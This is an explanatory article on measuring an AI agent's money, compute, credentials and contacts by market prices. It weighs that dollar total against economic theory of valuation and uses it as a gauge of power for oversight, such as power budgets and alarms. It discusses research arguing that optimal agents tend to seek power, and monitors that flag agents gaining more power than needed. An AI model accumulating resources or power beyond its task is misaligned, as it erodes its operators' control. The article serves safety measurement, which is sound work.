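# Using market prices to add up an AI agent's money, compute, access and contacts

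## What does it mean to value an AI agent's resources in dollars?

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps. It uses resources to plan, run other programs, send messages and adjust to the results. Some of these resources, such as money, computing time and digital assets, trade on markets. Others hardly trade at all, such as a password that opens a company's systems or a buyer at another firm who answers the agent's emails. One way to measure how much an agent holds is to multiply the quantity of each resource by its market price and add up the results. This sum, the agent's *dollar total*, counts what the agent controls, even if someone else legally owns it. For example, if an agent can send payments from a company's bank account without asking anyone, the balance belongs in its total.

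Accountants value firms in much this way, and statisticians do the same for whole economies. Researchers already use a version of this sum to score AI agents in simulated businesses. It is harder to say whether the sum can also measure an agent's power, meaning roughly what the resources would let a capable agent do, whatever its goals.

### Why anyone would want a single number

The most obvious use of a dollar value is to cap an agent's total resources. *Formalizing Agents, Power, and Authority*, a web page on how much to delegate to AI systems, proposes a "power budget" under which no component of a system may have more power than it needs. To check an inventory of forty items against a single limit, someone must first convert the items into one quantity.

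A number would also help in training, where a penalty is an amount that the training algorithm subtracts from the agent's reward. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a survey of safety research directions, suggests penalising models directly for seeking power, and using other models to predict how much power a task requires before an agent starts it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) develops attainable utility preservation, a method meant to limit an agent's impact on the world. In small grid worlds, and in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, it produced cautious behaviour that kept options open. Like a penalty for seeking power, the method needs a measurable quantity to keep low, though it doesn't use prices.

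Once an agent is running, its dollar total could serve as an alarm. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* describes hypothetical models that watch other agents and identify those gaining more power than necessary. If an agent's total went from $5,000 to $50,000 over a weekend, its operator would probably want to know why.

There is also a practical reason to focus on resources. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that any agent with goals needs resources, above all compute (processing time on suitable chips). More compute lets an agent run more copies of itself, with more reasoning steps and more memory, and an agent without any compute stops running. Whoever controls an agent's resources can therefore influence what it can achieve, and a running total would at least record how much there is to control.

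### From resources to power

In this literature, "power" means the ability to reach many different goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines the power of a situation as the best result an agent could achieve from there, averaged over a range of possible goals. In the paper's toy example, each goal gives every state of a small world a random score between 0 and 1. An agent stuck forever in one state gets that state's score, which averages 1/2. An agent that can choose which of two states to settle in gets the higher of the two scores, which averages 2/3. The second agent therefore has more power, and this comparison doesn't require specifying either agent's goal. Outside toy worlds, the standard example is money, which is useful for many purposes.

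Nobody can compute this average for a real agent in a real economy. Turner and colleagues note that finding the best course of action is hard enough for one goal, let alone for uncountably many. The average also depends on which goals it includes. If the only goal is to stay in a dead end, then the dead end confers maximal power. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) still treats power as the ability to attain a wide range of goals, and notes that researchers have replaced an earlier metric with proxies because it was hard to compute. Holdings are a cruder proxy, but an auditor can count them.

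The formal support for this proxy is real but thin. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, state it as follows. Call a complete plan of action a policy, let Π₁ be the set of policies open to an agent now, and let Π₂ be a larger set that contains all of Π₁. Write V(π) for the expected value of following policy π. Then

best attainable V in Π₂ ≥ best attainable V in Π₁.

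Adding options cannot lower the best value an agent can attain, because the agent can ignore the new ones. For example, an agent with an extra $10,000 can leave it unspent.

The inequality requires that the goal and the environment stay the same and that the old options remain available, at no extra cost and with their old values. In practice, acquiring resources takes time, changes the environment and may provoke a response from other people, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the calculation must include all of this. Even when the conditions hold, the gain can be zero. The inequality also doesn't show whether a trained agent would use the new options well, or how much an option is worth, which a price is supposed to measure.

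Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats power as the range of outcomes, with their probabilities, that an agent can bring about. If one choice makes possible everything that another does and more, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to take the first. If the choice widens the range in every direction, such an agent is almost certain to take it. He gives money, energy and compute as examples of resources that might do this, though he adds that this step "involves quite a bit of idealization".

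He also proves that when a choice opens some possibilities and closes others, as most real choices do, there is often no way to rank the options by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. For example, an agent with $50,000 and an agent that can log in to a hospital's records can each do things the other cannot. A dollar total would still rank the two, but only by what buyers in the market happen to pay for those resources.

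### The formula

Suppose an agent controls n kinds of resource, in quantities q₁ to qₙ, with market prices p₁ to pₙ. Then

dollar total = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ.

The price is the *weight* of each resource, the number that multiplies its quantity before it joins the others in the sum.

Two tests of AI agents use this formula on a small scale. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent runs a simulated vending machine, and its main score is its final net worth, which counts cash in hand, cash still in the machine, and unsold products at the wholesale price. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent 20 machines, a shared warehouse and 40,000 yuan, and lets it trade for 180 simulated days. The agent's final net assets are its cash plus its unexpired stock at unit cost, whether that stock is on a shelf, in the warehouse or on the way.

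Shi and colleagues value stock at cost, so buying 100 yuan of drinks with 100 yuan of cash leaves net assets unchanged. The same is true of any dollar total, as long as the agent buys at the price the formula uses. The total therefore doesn't rise even when a purchase makes the agent more powerful, as when it spends idle cash on exactly what it was missing.

The choice of price also matters. The simulator assumes gross margins of 50 to 60 percent on snacks, so a snack costs the agent 40 to 50 percent of what a customer pays for it. At shelf prices, the same boxes would count for 2 to 2.5 times as much as they do at cost. This is harmless in a business test, where every contestant faces the same rule and the score is only meant to show who ran the better business, but a measure of power has to meet a stricter standard.

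### Why use prices as the weights?

Combining different kinds of resources into a single number requires a weight for each. *Formalizing Agents, Power, and Authority* also uses a weighted sum of the resources under an agent's control. Each weight reflects how easily that resource converts into others, so money gets a high weight. The page does not give a value for that weight or for the relative weight of a gigabyte of data.

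Economists face this problem when they rank countries. Ravallion (2011), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, contrasts measures such as gross domestic product, which add up quantities at their prices, with indices whose producers are free to choose the weights. One poverty index gives health, education and living standards a third each. An index that guides the World Bank's cheap lending gives governance a weight of 0.68. Neither market data nor economic theory determines these weights, and a different panel could have chosen others. In Oxfam's *Guest Blog*, Ravallion compared the poverty index to adding up apples and oranges without knowing their relative price. Decancq and Lugo, in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, write that setting weights involves value judgements, and ask index-makers to state them openly.

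Prices spare the auditor much of this. They put chip-hours and crypto tokens in a common unit. For widely traded goods they are public, so an outsider can check the sum, and they change with conditions without a committee having to revise them. Unlike most expert scores, they also come from people who spent their own money. Whether they are the right weights depends on market conditions. Ravallion endorses them for national income only where markets are complete, competitive and undistorted. He does not object to measuring in money, as long as the components and prices are the right ones.

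### Price, value and cost

"The right price" is ambiguous even for an ordinary object. Take a plumber who owns three similar vans (all the figures are invented).

Strangers buy and sell vans like hers for about $12,000, which is the *market price*. United Nations guidance on national accounts describes market prices as those paid between two independent parties, so the $5,000 she once paid her brother for his old van does not count. This accounting definition does not require competition, so a sale by a monopolist is still a market transaction.

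A dealer would charge her $13,000 for another van like hers and pay her $11,000 for one she owns. These are the *buying price* and the *selling price*, and the dealer keeps the difference.

*Marginal value* is how much one more unit of a resource adds to what its holder can achieve. If a business owner employs three plumbers and has a van for each, a fourth van would be a spare for days when another breaks down. It might be worth only $2,000 to her, even if its market price is $12,000. As the United Nations guidance notes, a person will pay less for each further unit of most goods.

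Suppose the local hospital accepts bids only from firms with three vans on call. She can bid with her fleet, but couldn't with only two vans. A holding's *strategic value* is what the whole holding makes possible in this way. It can come from crossing a threshold, as here, from making other resources useful, or from letting the owner block other people, as owning the strip of land between a house and the road does.

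If the owner had to close the business by Friday, the dealer might offer her $27,000 for all three vans. That is their *liquidation value*, the cash she would get by selling them all. It works out to $9,000 a van, well below the usual selling price, because she is in a hurry and has three to sell at once. If thieves took one van, she would pay $13,000 for another and perhaps $2,000 for shelving and lettering, so the van's *replacement cost* is $15,000.

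The same van is therefore worth $9,000, $12,000 or $15,000, depending on the purpose of the valuation, and the same is true of an AI agent's resources. An operator worried about how much cash an agent could raise by tomorrow needs the liquidation value of its holdings, while one deciding whether confiscation would set the agent back needs the replacement cost. A dollar total based on market prices will be close to either figure only when the gaps between these values are small.

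### An example agent

In this invented example, a small firm uses an agent to buy parts and to maintain software for its clients. Every quantity and price in the table is an assumption. The agent has rented eight H100s, which are chips that Nvidia makes for training and running AI models, for a month of 730 hours.

| Holding | Assumed quantity | Assumed price | Amount in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
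| Cash | $20,000 | face value | $20,000 |
| Time on H100 chips | 8 × 730 = 5,840 chip-hours | $3 per chip-hour | $17,520 |
| A little-traded crypto token | 20,000 units | $1, at the last trade | $20,000 |
| Administrator credential at a client firm | 1 | none | $0 |
| Long working relationship with a supplier's purchasing manager | 1 | none | $0 |
| **Dollar total** | | | **$57,520** |

Only the cash figure needs no justification, since its price, liquidation value and replacement cost are all $20,000. The chip row uses a buying price, which is what the agent would pay for the same hours again, and doesn't show whether the agent could sell them. The agent has the use of the chips for a month but doesn't own them, so halfway through the month the row falls to $8,760 even if the agent hasn't used them. The token makes up more than a third of the total, and its value is based entirely on the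 price in one past trade.

The zeros in the last two rows are a convention, used because neither holding has a market price. The credential may still let the agent read or change a client's systems, and the purchasing manager may do it favours that a stranger could not get. If the agent lost both, its dollar total would remain $57,520.

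## When are market prices the right weights?

Market prices are exactly the right weights when an agent can exchange anything it holds for anything it wants at those prices. An agent with $20,000 of cash is then as well off as one with $20,000 of chip time, because either can be exchanged for the other. Few real holdings meet this condition. Economists worked out what the condition requires, and how misleading a sum at market prices can be when it isn't met, mostly while trying to value national output.

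### The best case for prices

Suppose the agent can buy or sell any amount of each resource at a single posted price, instantly and without fees. Suppose also that it is a *price taker*, a trader too small to change prices. Then the combinations of resources it can obtain depend only on the total dollar value of what it holds.

The proof takes three steps. Let W be the agent's dollar total.

1. The agent can sell everything it holds, which leaves it with W in cash.
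2. With that cash it can buy any combination of quantities x₁ to xₙ for which p₁x₁ + … + pₙxₙ ≤ W.
3. It cannot obtain a combination that costs more than W, because every trade swaps things of equal price and leaves the total unchanged.

Two agents with the same total can therefore obtain exactly the same combinations, and an agent with a larger total can obtain all of those and more. Extra options cannot lower the best value an agent can attain, so the richer of two equally capable agents can do at least as well as the other at any goal. One agent's set of options always contains the other's, so Tarsney's difficulty, that two agents can each do things the other cannot, doesn't arise here.

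For an invented example, suppose the best result an agent can attain is

V = √(cash × compute),

with both amounts in thousands of dollars at market prices. This agent needs both resources: without compute it can't plan, and without cash it can't pay anyone. One agent holds 20 of cash and 20 of compute, and another holds 39 of cash and 1 of compute, so each has a dollar total of $40,000. With free trade, the second agent spends 19 of its cash on compute and both attain 20. If neither can trade, the first still attains 20, but the second attains only √39, or about 6.2. The dollar total treats the two agents as equal in both cases, and is right only in the first.

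### Marginal values and the multiplier

The agent with 39 of cash and 1 of compute stops buying compute at 20 because the marginal values of cash and compute are then equal. At the start, V rises at a rate of about 3.1 per extra $1,000 of compute but only about 0.08 per extra $1,000 of cash, so the agent gains by swapping cash for compute. As it swaps, compute becomes less scarce and cash more so, until at 20 and 20 each has a marginal value of 0.5 and a further swap would gain nothing.

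The same reasoning works for any two resources that an agent holds and can trade freely. If a chip-hour costs $3 and a token costs $1, an optimising agent trades until one more chip-hour is worth exactly three times as much to it as one more token. If the chip-hour were worth five times as much, the agent could sell three tokens, buy a chip-hour and come out ahead. So at the optimum

marginal value of resource i = λ × pᵢ

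for every resource the agent holds. The number λ, which economists call the *multiplier*, is the value to the agent of one more dollar. In the example, an agent with W to spend puts half into each resource and attains W/2, so λ is 0.5 per thousand dollars.

Two agents with different goals will hold different things, but if both trade freely at the same prices, they end up with the same ratios between their marginal values. An outsider can read those ratios off a price list without knowing what either agent wants, which is the main reason to use prices to measure power.

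*A Mathematical Theory of Value* (Qian, 2026), a preprint, applies the multiplier to populations of AI agents. Each agent divides a budget E among several parts of its goal, with logarithmic returns to each. If the weights on the parts add up to K, one more unit of budget is worth K/E, so doubling the budget halves the value of the next unit. Qian's conclusion that agents trade until their multipliers are equal seems too strong for agents with different goals. Doubling every weight in an agent's goal would double its multiplier without changing its choices, so two agents' multipliers have no common scale. The dollar total requires only that agents value extra units of the resources in the same ratios, which trade at posted prices achieves.

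### Small changes and large differences

Now change an optimising agent's holdings slightly, by amounts Δq₁ to Δqₙ. Each change contributes its quantity times its marginal value, so

change in V ≈ λ × (p₁Δq₁ + … + pₙΔqₙ).

The expression in brackets is the change in the dollar total. The agent could rearrange its holdings in response, but this would barely change the result, because at the optimum, moving a dollar from one resource to another gains about as much as it loses. Economists call this the *envelope* argument.

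Close to the optimum, prices are good weights even for an agent that can no longer trade. If the agent with 20 and 20 loses $500 of cash and gains $1,000 of compute, its dollar total rises by $500, so the formula predicts that V will rise by 0.25. Without further trade, V actually rises by √(19.5 × 21) − 20, or about 0.24.

Fleurbaey (2008) states the same rule for consumers in *Individual well-being and social welfare*, a set of notes on alternatives to gross domestic product, but adds that the consumer must already hold some of every good involved. Otherwise, a change can raise the total and still leave the consumer worse off. For example, an agent that trades $500 of cash for $1,000 of tokens it can neither use nor resell has a higher dollar total but can do less.

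The approximation gets worse as holdings move away from the optimum. The rows below, in thousands of dollars, all have the same total.

| Cash | Compute | Dollar total | V with free trade | V without trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20.0 |
| 21 | 19 | 40 | 20 | 20.0 |
| 25 | 15 | 40 | 20 | 19.4 |
| 30 | 10 | 40 | 20 | 17.3 |
| 39 | 1 | 40 | 20 | 6.2 |

Moving $5,000 from compute to cash reduces what the agent can attain by about 3 percent, but moving $19,000 reduces it by 69 percent. The sum at market prices is therefore reasonable for tracking an agent whose well-balanced holdings change a little from day to day, but poor for comparing two agents that hold very different things and can't easily trade them.

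Prices can rank even very different holdings in one case. Fleurbaey explains that a consumer who chooses one bundle when a cheaper one was also affordable must prefer the chosen one. So an agent that chose 20 and 20 when it had $40,000 to spend would be worse off with any holding worth less than $40,000 at the same prices. But a holding worth more than $40,000 isn't necessarily better. A holding of 60 of cash and 1 of compute is worth $61,000, yet without trade it gives the agent only 7.7.

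This comparison also depends on the chooser's own goal. Fleurbaey notes that two countries can each be better off than the other by their own preferences. Similarly, two agents with different goals could each be right to refuse to swap holdings, and the question of which holds more may then have no answer.

### Lessons from national income

In 1940 the British economist John Hicks asked what justified valuing each good in national income at its market price, a practice statisticians had mostly taken for granted. He wanted to know whether prices mattered in their own right or stood in for something else, such as marginal utility (what one more unit is worth to a buyer) or marginal cost (what one more unit costs to make).

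What a good is worth to its buyer can differ from what it costs to make. If a bottle of spirits sells for $12, of which $2 is tax, the last bottle sold is worth about $12 to its buyer but costs the maker about $10. Hicks took up the subject because the statisticians Colin Clark and Arthur Bowley disagreed about whether to add such taxes to the total. When buyers and sellers face the same price, value and cost are equal, so nobody has to decide which one the price stands for. In *Hicks's Valuation of Social income*, an appraisal of his work, Chiodi and Ditta (1999) argue that nobody can measure social income without first saying what the measure is for.

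Paul Samuelson reached a more damaging conclusion in *Evaluation of Real National Income* (1950). According to the encyclopedia article *Paul Samuelson*, he demonstrated that an index of national income cannot show which of two social options has possibilities lying entirely outside the other's. The same problem affects agents that can't trade. An agent with $39,000 of cash and $2,000 of compute has a higher total than one with $20,000 of each. It can make a $30,000 payment that the other can't, but it can't run a job that needs $15,000 of compute. Neither agent can do everything the other can, and the totals of $41,000 and $40,000 don't show this.

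Prices did better in *On the Welfare Significance of National Product in a Dynamic Economy* (Weitzman, 1976). Net national product, Y, is what a country consumes, C, plus its net investment, I, valued at the market price of capital, p. Weitzman showed that in an idealised competitive economy this total also describes the future: it equals the constant level of consumption that would be worth as much, in present value, as the consumption the economy will actually have. Mukoyama (2021), in *Weitzman (1976)*, gives a short proof for an economy with one consumption good and one capital good. If people discount the future at a rate ρ, competition makes the total grow at

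dY/dt = ρ × pI = ρ × (Y − C),

and solving this equation for Y gives the result. For example, suppose a country consumes $90 billion a year and invests $10 billion, with a discount rate of 5 percent. Its total is $100 billion and is growing by $0.5 billion a year. Its future consumption has the same present value as a steady $100 billion a year.

Weitzman and Löfgren (1997) say in *On the Welfare Significance of Green Accounting as Taught by Parable* that, if technology does not change over time, a version of the total that also subtracts the depletion of natural resources exactly measures an economy's "future power to consume". That is close to what a dollar total is supposed to measure for an agent.

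Dasgupta (2008), in *The Welfare Economic Theory of Green National Accounts*, rejects this reading of national product because it treats an extra dollar of consumption as equally valuable to rich and poor generations, which conflicts with how people actually save and spend. He also objects to the literature's common assumption that the economy is already in its best possible state and has a market for everything, since green accounting is meant to deal with things that have no market.

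*A Contribution to the Theory of Welfare Accounting* (Weitzman, 2001) shows that the difference in welfare between two very different economies equals the difference in income plus *consumer surplus*, the most buyers would have paid minus what they did pay. Calculating the surplus requires both prices and a demand curve, which shows how much people would buy at each price. Dasgupta likewise says that shadow prices alone are not enough to evaluate a project that is large relative to the economy. An agent with $39,000 of cash and almost no compute would pay far more than the market price for its first few hours on a chip, so most of its gain from trade is consumer surplus.

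### Agents with different time horizons

Some agents need results this week and others can wait for years, so a measure meant to work for any goal must also work for any degree of patience. In the early twentieth century, the American economist Irving Fisher showed that this is possible if everyone can borrow and lend at the same interest rate. Under his *separation* result, the investment with the highest present value is then the best one for any owner, however impatient.

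Suppose a project costs $10,000 today and pays $11,500 in a year, and the interest rate is 5 percent for both saving and borrowing. An agent with $10,000 will take the project whether it prefers to spend now or later. If it prefers to spend later, it will have $11,500 next year instead of the $10,500 it would have from saving. If it prefers to spend now, it can invest its $10,000, borrow $10,952 against the coming payment, and spend that today.

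The two agents no longer agree if the impatient one has to borrow at 20 percent. It could then raise only $9,583 against the payment, so it would do better to skip the project and spend its $10,000, while the patient agent would still accept. A high present value is even less useful to an agent that needs cash today and cannot borrow at all.

Dasgupta describes a family in a competitive market economy with an equation that contains the same idea:

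dW/dt = rW − C,

where W is the market value of everything the family owns, r is the interest rate and C is its rate of consumption. The mix of assets does not appear in the equation. Under these assumptions, a family with $1 million in land and a family with $1 million in shares face the same choices about how much to spend and when.

### Shadow prices and the bounds from choice

When markets are incomplete, the correct weight for a small change is the resource's *shadow price*, its marginal value in dollars to a particular holder, whether or not anyone sells it. It equals the marginal value of the resource divided by the marginal value of cash. For the agent with 39 of cash and 1 of compute, this is 3.1 / 0.08, or about 39. If the agent can't trade, a small amount of extra compute is therefore worth about 39 times its market price to that agent. At a market price of $3 a chip-hour, its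 shadow price for a chip-hour is about $117.

Dasgupta uses shadow prices to build an index for a whole economy. He defines the shadow price of a stock (such as machinery, education or forest) as the rate at which long-run well-being rises with that stock. He then multiplies each stock by its shadow price and adds the results. A small project improves well-being exactly when it raises this sum with the shadow prices held fixed. A dollar total is calculated the same way, but with market prices as the weights. He writes that market prices equal shadow prices in a competitive economy with the right taxes and subsidies, but that elsewhere they are good approximations only for certain goods.

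Economists have valued longer life expectancy in poor countries by what governments spend on public health, and also by how much people value additional years of life. Dasgupta reports that the second method gives substantially higher figures, and takes the gap as a sign that those economies are far from their optimum. Identical objects can also have different shadow prices, such as a lathe in a car factory and one in a tractor factory.

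An outsider usually can't calculate a shadow price, because that would require knowing the agent's goal and everything it could do. The agent's choices can still narrow the range. If the agent could sell one unit for $2 and keeps it, then the unit is worth at least $2 to it, since otherwise it would do better to sell. If it could buy another for $3 and doesn't, another is worth at most $3 to it. So

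selling price ≤ shadow price ≤ buying price.

Herczegh and Prokaj (2015), in *Shadow Price in the Power Utility Case*, study an investor who divides money between a bank account and a stock and pays a fee in proportion to every trade. The investor does nothing while the marginal value of the stock, in cash, lies strictly between the selling price and the buying price, and would trade at once if it moved outside that range. For a standard family of preferences and sufficiently small fees, they prove that there is a single fee-free price, always within the range, at which the investor would make the same trades.

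Suppose the example agent could resell its chip time for $2 an hour and buy more at $3, and does neither. One more chip-hour is then worth between $2 and $3 to it. Its 5,840 hours are worth at least $11,680, because it could have sold them for that. If it could always buy the hours back in time, losing them would cost it at most $17,520. The dollar total uses the upper figure.

These bounds depend on the agent knowing about the offers, having permission to accept them, and choosing well. If an agent keeps tokens only because it has forgotten about them, that doesn't show they are worth more to it than their selling price. The upper bound also requires some spare cash, since an agent with an empty account may fail to buy something it values at ten times the price.

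Neither bound exists for a resource that nobody can trade. The example agent can't sell its administrator credential or buy a second one, so we can't infer the credential's value from the agent keeping it or not having another. The credential could be worth $50 to the agent or $5 million, and so could the agent's relationship with the purchasing manager.

### Would physical units be safer?

One objection to measuring in money at all comes from capital theory, the branch of economics that deals with machines and other durable means of production. A machine that earns $1,000 a year forever is worth $20,000 when the interest rate is 5 percent and $10,000 when it is 10 percent, although the machine hasn't changed. In the 1950s the British economist Joan Robinson pressed her colleagues to say what units they were measuring capital in, since its money value depends on the interest rate that theories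 of capital were supposed to explain.

In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) measure US computing equipment by the calculations it can perform per second, which they consider "more defensible" than the usual practice of adding up capital in money. In their data, almost all the growth in computing capacity came from the falling price of computation. Spending on equipment changed much less, so a measure in dollars would have missed most of the growth.

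Physical units are safer for following one resource over time, but they can't combine different resources. To relate research output to both computing capacity and the number of researchers, Douglas and Verstyuk use the formula

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α),

where K is computing capacity, L is the number of researchers and A is productivity. The exponent α determines how much computing counts relative to people. They set it at 0.20 by looking at the share of income in research organisations that doesn't go to wages, on the assumption that markets pay labour and capital competitively. So the weight still comes from money and markets, even though the quantities are physical. Anyone who wants to know whether 5,840 chip-hours give an agent more power than $20,000 in cash will face the same problem.

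### The assumptions

The table lists what the case for prices assumes, with an example of how each assumption could fail for an AI agent.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent can buy and sell every resource. | A client's administrator credential has no market. |
| The buying price and the selling price are the same. | Chip time costs $3 an hour to buy and resells for $2. |
| The price holds for any amount. | Selling all 20,000 tokens at once pushes their price below $1. |
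| The agent can trade in time. | It needs compute within an hour, and the token sale takes a week. |
| It can borrow and lend at one interest rate. | No lender will deal with it. |
| It knows the prices, may trade, and trades well. | Its operator forbids sales, or it misjudges what it needs. |
| Prices stay the same for the period in question. | The price of chip time halves before the agent uses its hours. |
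| Its results depend only on what it holds itself. | It gains by keeping chips away from a competitor. |
| Without free trade, its holdings are near the optimum and its marginal values change smoothly. | It has almost no compute, or one more chip would let it run a program that needs nine. |

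## Why can a resource be worth more or less to the agent than its price?

Multiplying a resource's market price by the amount an agent holds can badly misstate what the holding is worth to the agent, even if the price is accurate for one more unit. The first units are often far more useful than the last, and some holdings matter because they cross a threshold or complete a set. The price also reflects what other buyers can do with the resource, and the agent may be able to do more or less with it.

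### Water, diamonds and the last unit

In 1776 Adam Smith observed that water is very useful and costs almost nothing, while diamonds have little use and cost a lot. Later economists explained the puzzle by distinguishing the value of the last unit from the value of the whole supply.

Take an invented household that would pay $200 for its first cubic metre of water in a month, $178 for the second, and $22 less for each one after that, so that the tenth is worth $2. At a price of $2 it buys ten and pays $20. The ten together are worth

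200 + 178 + … + 2 = 10 × (200 + 2) / 2 = $1,010,

so the household's consumer surplus is $990. It also owns a diamond that sells for $900, and would pay at most $950 to keep it. At market prices the diamond counts for 45 times as much as the water, yet the household would rather lose the diamond than go without water for a month.

The price is still the right weight for a small change, since losing one cubic metre costs the household $2. It is also right for losing all ten if the tap still works, because the household can refill its tank for $20. The $1,010 matters only if the household can't get more water. Most of the surplus therefore comes from being able to buy more water at $2 per cubic metre.

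The same distinction applies to an agent that holds $20,000 each of cash and compute and attains √(cash × compute), measured in thousands of dollars, so it starts at 20. Suppose its operator confiscates the compute, which halves the agent's dollar total to $20,000. If the agent can still buy compute, it spends half its cash on it and attains 10, half of what it attained before. If the operator also blocks purchases, the agent attains 0, although its dollar total is still $20,000.

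Price times quantity can also be too high. Suppose the household receives 100 cubic metres of water that it can't sell, and it has no use for more than ten. At $2 each, the 100 cubic metres count for $200, but $180 of that is for water that doesn't benefit the household. If it could sell the extra 90 at $2 each, the $180 would be correct.

### How quickly do returns to spending fall?

Researchers can measure an AI agent's equivalent of the household's demand curve by giving the agent more to spend and recording how its results change. The budget is usually counted in text tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads or writes (unrelated to the crypto token in the example agent's holdings). Providers charge by the token, so a token budget is roughly a money budget.

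The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran such tests on six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, allowing far more tokens than most published tests do (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). Each model made ten runs at every task, five with feedback on whether its answers were right and five without. The agents could submit answers repeatedly, and a summary replaced older text when their working memory filled up. The table shows the average gain when the token budget was raised from the usual level, taken as the top of the range in common use.

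| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Raised budget | Average gain, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

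On HealthBench, using 625 times as many tokens barely improved scores, yet a dollar total would value the larger budget at 625 times the smaller one. On Humanity's Last Exam, extra tokens did help, but gaining 12 points took about 78 times as many. These figures are averages across models, whose results varied widely, especially on FrontierMath, where the test used only 12 problems.

Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports this as a *time horizon*, the length of cybersecurity task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. Raising the budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, increased one recent model's horizon about sixfold, from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. At the frontier, the same increase raised the horizon about sevenfold, from roughly 2 hours to 14.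 The same tokens at the same price were therefore worth more to one agent than to another.

Extra resources can still add a lot to what an agent can achieve even when they add less and less to its test score. In a July 2026 note on metrics, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, points out that going from 95 to 100 percent reliability can be far more valuable than going from 40 to 45. An agent that must get twenty steps right in a row succeeds about 36 percent of the time at 95 percent reliability per step, and always at 100 percent. The last few points may therefore be worth paying for even if the score seems to flatten near the top.

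Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, argues that returns fall faster for spending on agents than for spending on people. He reasons that, broadly, an agent can either do a task more cheaply than a person or can't do it at all, so a firm soon runs out of tasks to spend extra money on. He concludes that a firm may spend little on agents even when they are very valuable to it.

To see why, let V = f(E) be the value a firm gets from spending E on agents. A firm that maximises V − E stops when the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar, so f′(E) = 1. The *elasticity* of the curve, ε, is the percentage rise in value from a 1 percent rise in spending:

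ε = f′(E) × E / V = E / V at the optimum.

If the elasticity ε is 0.2, a firm that spends $10,000 on a resource gets $50,000 of value from it, though price times quantity is only $10,000. If the elasticity stays at 0.2, spending another $10,000 raises the value by only about 15 percent, or $7,400. Price times quantity therefore understates the value of what the firm already has and overstates the value of doubling it.

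Cunningham's derivation adds the value from agents and the value from people as separate amounts, which leaves out any task they do better together. The note on metrics also draws agents' curves as flattening sooner than people's, and says this seems accurate for most tasks today but could change.

### Thresholds

Average success across many tasks can appear to rise smoothly with an agent's token budget even when each task is all or nothing. About 8 percent of the tasks in AISI's set of narrow cybersecurity exercises were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. In a longer exercise, The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million. An agent with 25 million tokens might get further than one with 15 million, but judging by those results, neither would finish.

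Suppose the example agent wins a contract that pays $40,000 for a computation needing 6,000 chip-hours, and an incomplete result is useless. The agent has 5,840 hours and no other use for them. If chip time is on sale at $3 an hour, it can buy the missing 160 hours for $480 and is nearly as well off as if it had the full amount. If every supplier has sold out, the missing hours are worth up to $40,000 to the agent, or $250 each, and the hours it already has are worth nothing to it unless it finds more. In both cases, the dollar total includes the agent's 5,840 hours at $3 each, or $17,520.

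Voting creates similar thresholds. Suppose a company has 100 shares, each with one vote and a market price of $1,000. Shareholders A and B own 49 shares each and C owns 2. A decision needs more than 50 votes, so any two shareholders can pass it together, but none can pass it alone.

In 1954 Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a measure of each voter's power. If voters join a coalition one at a time, the arrival of one of them turns it into a majority. A voter's *Shapley–Shubik index* is the share of all possible joining orders in which that voter's arrival does this.

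| Order of joining | Votes after each arrival | Who completes the majority |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 49, 98, 100 | B |
| A, C, B | 49, 51, 100 | C |
| B, A, C | 49, 98, 100 | A |
| B, C, A | 49, 51, 100 | C |
| C, A, B | 2, 51, 100 | A |
| C, B, A | 2, 51, 100 | B |

Each shareholder completes the majority in two of the six orders, so each has an index of one third. C has as much voting power as A, even though C's shares are worth $2,000 at the market price and A's $49,000.

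If A buys one of C's shares, A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1. Every majority must then include A, whose index rises to two thirds. If A also buys C's other share, A has 51 votes, an index of 1 and control of the company. A 52nd share would add nothing to A's voting power. The index assumes that shareholders are equally likely to join a coalition in any order, which would be a poor assumption if, say, A and C were sisters who tended to vote together.

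### What buyers pay for control

People pay extra for control of a company. Dyck and Zingales (2004), in *Private benefits of control*, studied 393 sales of controlling blocks of shares in 39 countries. They compared the price the buyer paid per share with the exchange price of an ordinary share after the announcement. Small shareholders who buy at the exchange price get dividends but no say in running the company, so the difference is an estimate of what control alone is worth to the buyer.

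The working-paper version, *Private Benefits of Control* (Dyck and Zingales, 2002), describes the Ofer brothers' purchase of 53 percent of Israel Corporation in January 1999. They paid 508 shekels a share, while the exchange price after the announcement was 363. That was a 40 percent premium on 53 percent of the shares, so control was worth about 21 percent of the value of all the company's shares.

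Control was worth 14 percent of a company's equity on average, with country averages ranging from −4 percent in Japan to +65 percent in Brazil. The working paper, which covers 412 sales from 1990 to 2000, reports the same average and range. Its 14 percent gives every country equal weight, and the average across individual sales is 10 percent. Control was worth 3 percent or less in 14 countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom.

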